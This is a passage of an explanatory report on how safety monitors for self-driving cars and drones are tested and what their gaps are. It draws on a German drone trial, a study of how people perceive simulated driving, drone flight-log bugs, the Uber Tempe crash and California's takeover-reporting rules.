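Monitors that share a vehicle with other software can also interfere with it. To justify flying its monitors, the NASA team ran randomised tests to check that they wouldn't crash or use too much time or memory.

### Leaving the operational design domain on purpose

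Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) report the most informative numbers from any of these trials in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. At the German Aerospace Center, they tested a neural network for detecting people on a landing site for air taxis. A monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain they had prepared the network for.

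In October 2022, a six-rotor drone made 12 flights over an airfield in Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people, and took 6,993 images. Half of the flights were deliberately outside the domain.

| Condition | Operational design domain | Flights outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | up to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | within 10° of vertical | tilted 45° forwards or backwards |

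The researchers picked 587 images at random and marked all 684 human figures in them by hand. Across all the images, the network had a precision of 74 per cent and a recall of 51 per cent. In the images from inside the domain, its precision was 96 per cent and its recall 87 per cent. These results measure how well the network detects people and don't directly show how well the monitor predicts the network's mistakes.

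A recall of 51 per cent means that the network found about 349 figures and missed about 335. Even if all 349 were inside the domain, where recall was 87 per cent, the domain contained only about 401 figures, of which the network missed about 52. By this rough estimate, at least 283 of the 335 missed figures, more than four in five, were in images outside the domain, where the monitor should raise an alarm.

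This share would probably be lower in normal service, because pilots wouldn't leave the domain on half of their flights. The monitor also gives no warning of the network's mistakes inside the domain, where the network missed 13 per cent of the figures.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. They then measured the same four image properties as Dario and colleagues' runway monitor. Brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail hardly changed, but the number of edges clearly fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge score was at most 0.01 for the blurred images and at least 0.1 for images from the other flights. The flight tested only one kind of blur, however, and the runway monitor missed most errors under another kind.

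The monitor also timed the drone between waypoints. It detected that the drone took too long to reach the fourth waypoint and never came close enough to the ninth. The drone stayed within its planned corridor until the mission ended, so a tester who looked only for crashes or large detours would have missed both problems. Torens and colleagues don't explain what caused them.

Another flight ended after two minutes because of a power problem, which none of the monitors was designed to detect. The monitors also weren't connected to the autopilot, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have prevented an unsafe landing.

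### What real conditions add

Trials with real sensors can expose errors, such as the ghost points in PLUTO's data, that a simulator includes only if someone has thought to model them. A trial can also reveal that a monitor is hard to install safely. The German drone's monitor needed an unstable version of the PX4 autopilot software, which the researchers feared might fail in the air, so they ran the monitor on a second flight controller and left the flying to the first.

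The function monitor also has to wait briefly for a matching object before it reports a disagreement, because cameras and LiDAR deliver data at different rates. During a 0.2-second wait, a car at 20 km/h travels 1.1 metres, but a shorter wait may produce false alarms when one sensor is merely slower than the other. This problem would not appear in a simulation whose sensors always deliver their data together.

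These trials provide less evidence about weather. The PLUTO team had to adjust its blur check to outdoor light and tested the check by holding a cloth in front of the camera. The German flights took place in daylight and good weather. None of the teams reports results from rain, fog or snow, which researchers can imitate in a simulator.

### How many problems the monitors missed

None of these trials measured how often a monitor misses a real problem. A few successes say little about this. If a monitor catches only half of all dangerous scenes, it still has a 50 per cent chance of passing a test with one scene. If it catches every problem in n independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is below

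1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Problems tested, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the problems the vehicle will meet. A scene that developers stage to demonstrate their monitor is probably easier than average, and repeating it 299 times would mainly show that the monitor can handle that scene. Tests on public roads cover far more driving and a wider range of situations, but testers still need a way to find the problems the monitor missed.

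The Clausthal car records only after an alarm, so if it drives past a person whom neither monitor detects, there is no recording to examine. To find such cases, developers would also have to save randomly chosen stretches of driving and have people check them, much as Torens and colleagues did with their 587 images. This takes a lot of work when problems are rare. If the monitors miss one problem per 1,000 kilometres on average, a team that checks 100 randomly chosen kilometres has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one.

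## Human judgements, issue reports and road-test records

People may notice dangerous behaviour that a safety monitor missed because no rule covers it, and they describe it in survey answers, bug reports and accident investigations. These records reveal some problems that automatic checks miss and some that safety features cause, although they were not designed to measure what a safety feature contributes.

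### What 50 people thought of simulated drives

*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared an automatic check with the opinions of 50 people. The check passes a run unless the simulated car leaves its lane. It is a safety monitor with a single safety invariant, and researchers who generate tests for self-driving cars use it widely.

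The check measures only the car's position in the lane. The researchers show two runs that pass it but look unsafe. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h. In the other, it drives through a red light. If a fault makes a car run red lights but stay in its lane, d in the detection formula is zero for this check.

The participants watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on an ordinary screen, then in a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and finally in the headset from the driver's seat. In each view they had a warm-up, a run without obstacles and a run with obstacles. They rated the last two runs from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In extra CARLA runs, they controlled the speed with a keyboard while the software steered.

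The researchers measured each difference between two groups as the chance that a randomly picked rating from the first is higher than one randomly picked from the second, counting ties as half. A result of 50 per cent means no difference, and 100 per cent means that every rating in the first group is higher than every rating in the second.

| Ratings compared | Chance that the first is higher (safer) |
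|---|---|
| Passing runs and failing runs | 66% |
| Failing runs without obstacles and with them | 71% |
| Passing runs without obstacles and with them | 56% |
| Screen view, without obstacles and with them | 66% |
| Headset, outside view, without obstacles and with them | 65% |
| Headset, driver's seat, without obstacles and with them | 71% |
| Runs with speed control and without it | 60% |

People tended to rate passing runs as safer, but 66 per cent is far from full agreement. Among the failing runs, obstacles made a slightly larger difference to the ratings than passing or failing did across all runs. The check gives the same result for a car that rolls onto empty grass and one that leaves the road and hits something, while people considered the consequences. One participant wrote that a car that drove onto the grass wasn't very unsafe because nothing there posed a threat.

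The differences in ratings between passing runs with and without obstacles, and between the headset and the screen, were small enough to be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether the headset or the screen made people feel less safe. Obstacles lowered the ratings in all three views, most of all from the driver's seat.

The run with obstacles always came after the run without them, so some of these effects may have occurred because participants became more critical as they went on. Each participant also gave many ratings, but the statistical tests treated them all as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

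People who disagree with an automatic check aren't necessarily right. Of the 50 participants, 37 came from computer science, and the researchers didn't recruit participants as experts in road safety. Participants felt safer when they controlled the speed, although the software still steered and could crash the car. Their control also changed how the car drove, so the higher ratings may reflect safer driving, a feeling of control or both.

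The disagreements most useful to testers are runs that pass the check but that people consider unsafe, because these can show which rule is missing. For example, a comment about a red light can lead to a new safety invariant that a program checks on every run. The study compares groups of ratings, so it doesn't show how many passing runs most people would have considered unsafe. Testers would need that number to estimate the check's recall.

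### What drone users report

Di Sorbo, Zampetti and colleagues (2023) classified the safety concerns in issue reports that people who fly drones send to developers of open-source drone software, and in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation of Log Anomalies in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, argue that earlier studies categorised drone bugs but largely left out how the bugs relate to abnormal behaviour in flight, so they examined flight logs to study that relationship.

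The researchers started with 11,321 closed issues from PX4 and ArduPilot and found 2,036 bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. Only 178 of the reports for these bugs, about 9 per cent, included a flight log. Two of the researchers spent eight months sorting the logs by what they looked like and by the mistake in the code.

| Type of anomaly | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Instantaneous | A brief reading that is out of line with the rest |
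| W-type | Repeated swings up and down or from side to side |
| L-type | A sudden drop, then a steady level |
| Climb | A sudden rise, then a steady level |
| Deviation | A difference between the planned and the actual flight |
| Interruption | A gap in the data |

The mistakes in the code fell into six main groups:

- missing or badly chosen limits
- conflicts, for example between a command and a flight mode
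- wrong calculations
- software meant for another type of aircraft
- faulty switches between flight modes
- invalid data

The researchers could rarely tell from the type of anomaly which mistake had caused it. The 20 deviations came from eight kinds of mistake in 12 parts of the software. In one case, a wrong formula made a fixed-wing drone approach its landing off to one side. Its heading looked normal until the researchers compared it with the heading the software had requested, so a monitor that recorded only the actual heading would have missed the problem.

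The altitude dropped suddenly to zero in only 12 of the 178 logs, about 7 per cent. This suggests that a tester who looked only for crashes would miss most of these bugs, but the figure is rough because the researchers classified the first problem when one led to another. For example, they treated a drone that lost control, ran out of power and then crashed as a loss of control.

Missing or badly chosen limits caused 5 of the 12 crashes, more than any other group of mistakes, and in all five the software lacked a proper check. They caused the most crashes mainly because they were so common, accounting for about 62 of the 178 logs. About 8 per cent of those 62 ended in a crash, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be chance, so it is weak support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that mistakes of this kind are the most likely to cause a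 crash.

### When the safety feature was the problem

In some drone reports, a limit or an emergency function caused the problem. In one case, users lowered the drone's maximum speed but left its cruising speed higher. For example, with a maximum of 5 metres per second and a cruising speed of 8, the drone would speed up towards 8 until the limit slowed it, and then speed up again. These swings appeared in the log as a W-type anomaly. A tester who saw only the swings might have blamed the flight controller, although both settings were working as intended.

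The developers' fix lowers the cruising speed to the maximum allowed speed and sends the operator a message about the change. Without the message, the fix would have hidden the conflict between the two settings.

In another case, a time limit in the software that detects landings was too short, so the drone shut down in the air before it could complete its emergency landing. A third user had raised the minimum battery voltage. The drone flew only a few metres before it detected a low battery and switched to landing, although the user said there was enough charge left. Wang and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to tell from a log whether the battery or the software is at fault.

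They don't count how often a safety feature exposed a bug or caused one. Readers can't work this out from the categories either, because the one for limits includes missing checks, badly chosen settings and faulty noise filters, and only some of these belong to a safety feature.

The drone's surroundings also make reports harder to use. Environmental factors, such as temperature, wind and places where communication drops out, affected about a third of the logs. One anomaly appeared only in winds of 6 metres per second or more. A developer who tries to reproduce it on a calm day will see a normal flight and may doubt the report.

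### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a pedestrian during testing in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

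The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent.

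By then the software could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so it relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

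Braking at that point could still have reduced the speed of the impact. *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, puts the car's speed at 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 8 metres per second squared, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 miles per hour. This is a simple estimate, not an NTSB finding. According to *Blind Spot*, the software did not alert the operator until a second after it had recognised the emergency, which left her 0.2 seconds, too little time to respond.

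The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber officials said Volvo's system and Uber's were incompatible at the time because Volvo had designed the car for a human driver. *Blind Spot* says Uber limited its own software's emergency braking and steering because they were known to behave erratically. The article describes these functions as disabled, while the NTSB says more narrowly that the design ruled out emergency braking when a crash was already unavoidable.

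The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and lacking measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes too.

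The investigators concluded that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. They made a similar criticism of Uber's decision to use one operator in each car instead of two. Uber had made that decision less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

A camera in Uber's car filmed the operator, and the NTSB found that Uber could review such recordings but rarely did. The video from this trip shows her looking away from the road for long periods well before the crash. If operators behaved like this on earlier trips, the evidence may have been in recordings that nobody watched, and unwatched recordings add nothing to d in the detection formula.

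Volvo's system might have helped in the same way if it could have run as a cage that only observed. Engineers could then have examined the moments in its log when it would have braked and Uber's software did not. But the NTSB's findings concern protection on the road, and nobody knows whether such a log would have revealed this fault in time.

After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, *Fortune* reports. The car was then about 75 metres away, and it could have stopped by braking at less than 3 metres per second squared. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the revised software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

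### What takeovers by test drivers can reveal

A test driver who takes control of a car acts much like a safety cage, and the takeover can show testers where the software went wrong. For years, California required companies to report these takeovers as "disengagements". According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published to explain its 2026 rules, companies had to report any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

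The number of takeovers depends on the drivers as well as the software. In a hypothetical example, two companies use the same software and cover the same distance on the same roads. Each has 10 situations in which the car would crash if the driver did not take over.

| | Cautious drivers | Relaxed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 10 | 8 |
| Other takeovers | 40 | 2 |
| Takeovers reported | 50 | 10 |
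| Crashes | 0 | 2 |

The company with relaxed drivers reports a fifth as many takeovers and appears to have better software. Its drivers' takeovers have 80 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall, while the cautious drivers' takeovers have 20 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall. Someone who compares only the totals would reward the company whose cars crashed. Real companies also test on different roads, and testers learn less about the software from a thousand miles of empty motorway than from a thousand miles in a city centre.

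A good description of each takeover is more useful than the total number of takeovers. If a company records the sensor data and the software's planned path, its engineers can replay the moment in a simulator and check what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Outsiders can't do this with the published total.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that drop disengagement reports. The DMV says these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report failures that prevent the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, if the test driver takes over in response. They no longer have to report precautionary or routine takeovers. The industry had opposed expanding disengagement reports, arguing that other measures are more closely linked to safety, and the DMV agreed with that argument.

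The new measure should have higher precision, because fewer of the reported takeovers will be harmless, but its recall may be lower. In the invented example, some of the 40 "other" takeovers may have followed a real fault that would not have caused a crash that day. A tester would want to know about those takeovers, and the company can still record them, but it may never report them to the state.

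Companies also have to decide what counts as a failure. At Tempe, the software kept running and tracking the pedestrian, but it misjudged what she was and where she was going. If an attentive operator had taken over in time, one company might have reported a failure because the software could not drive safely, while another might have called the takeover a precaution because nothing had broken down. The DMV's explanation defines a failure as a "malfunction or degradation", which doesn't clearly settle such a case.

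The new rules cover more than takeovers. A company that wants to change the terms of its driverless testing permit must submit the past year's system failures, along with its crash reports and data on braking events. The DMV dropped a plan to require a full description of each braking event's cause, because companies would have had to collect and review the information by hand. It can still ask about particular incidents, but without a cause, a record of hard braking doesn't show whether the car avoided hitting a pedestrian or braked for a shadow.

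California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that some of the rules applied at once and others would follow over the next months. The emergency-response provisions, for example, came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules don't change, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

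### Why these records can't isolate a safety feature's effect

Suppose a database of drone reports contains 15 reports of a navigation fault from drones with a geofence and 5 from drones without one. The geofence may cause the fault. Or the fault may be equally common in both groups but easier to notice in drones with a geofence, because operators get a message whenever the drone turns back at the boundary. Or drones with a geofence may fly three times as often, and the geofence makes no difference.

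The database can't show which explanation is right. Reporting is selective, because an operator has to notice a problem and then report it. A geofence that turned drones back without a message might produce no reports, even if the fault were common. Wang and colleagues narrowed the sample further by keeping only confirmed, fixed bugs with a log. That made sense for a study of how bugs appear in logs, but their 178 cases don't represent everything that goes wrong in flight.

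To calculate how often a fault occurs, researchers would also need to know how many flights took place without a report. The drone records don't include that number. California collects the mileage of test cars, so researchers can calculate failures per mile, but two companies' rates could still differ because of their roads, their drivers or their definition of a failure.

Even complete reports and accurate distances wouldn't provide a comparison group of similar vehicles that did the same driving without the safety feature. Comparing one company's vehicles before and after a change doesn't fully solve this, because companies often change several things together. After the Tempe crash, Uber revised its software, allowed Volvo's warning and braking functions to work alongside it, put a second operator back in each car and began to monitor the operators' attention in real time. If its cars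 had then had fewer accidents, no one could have told from the accident record alone which of these changes was responsible.
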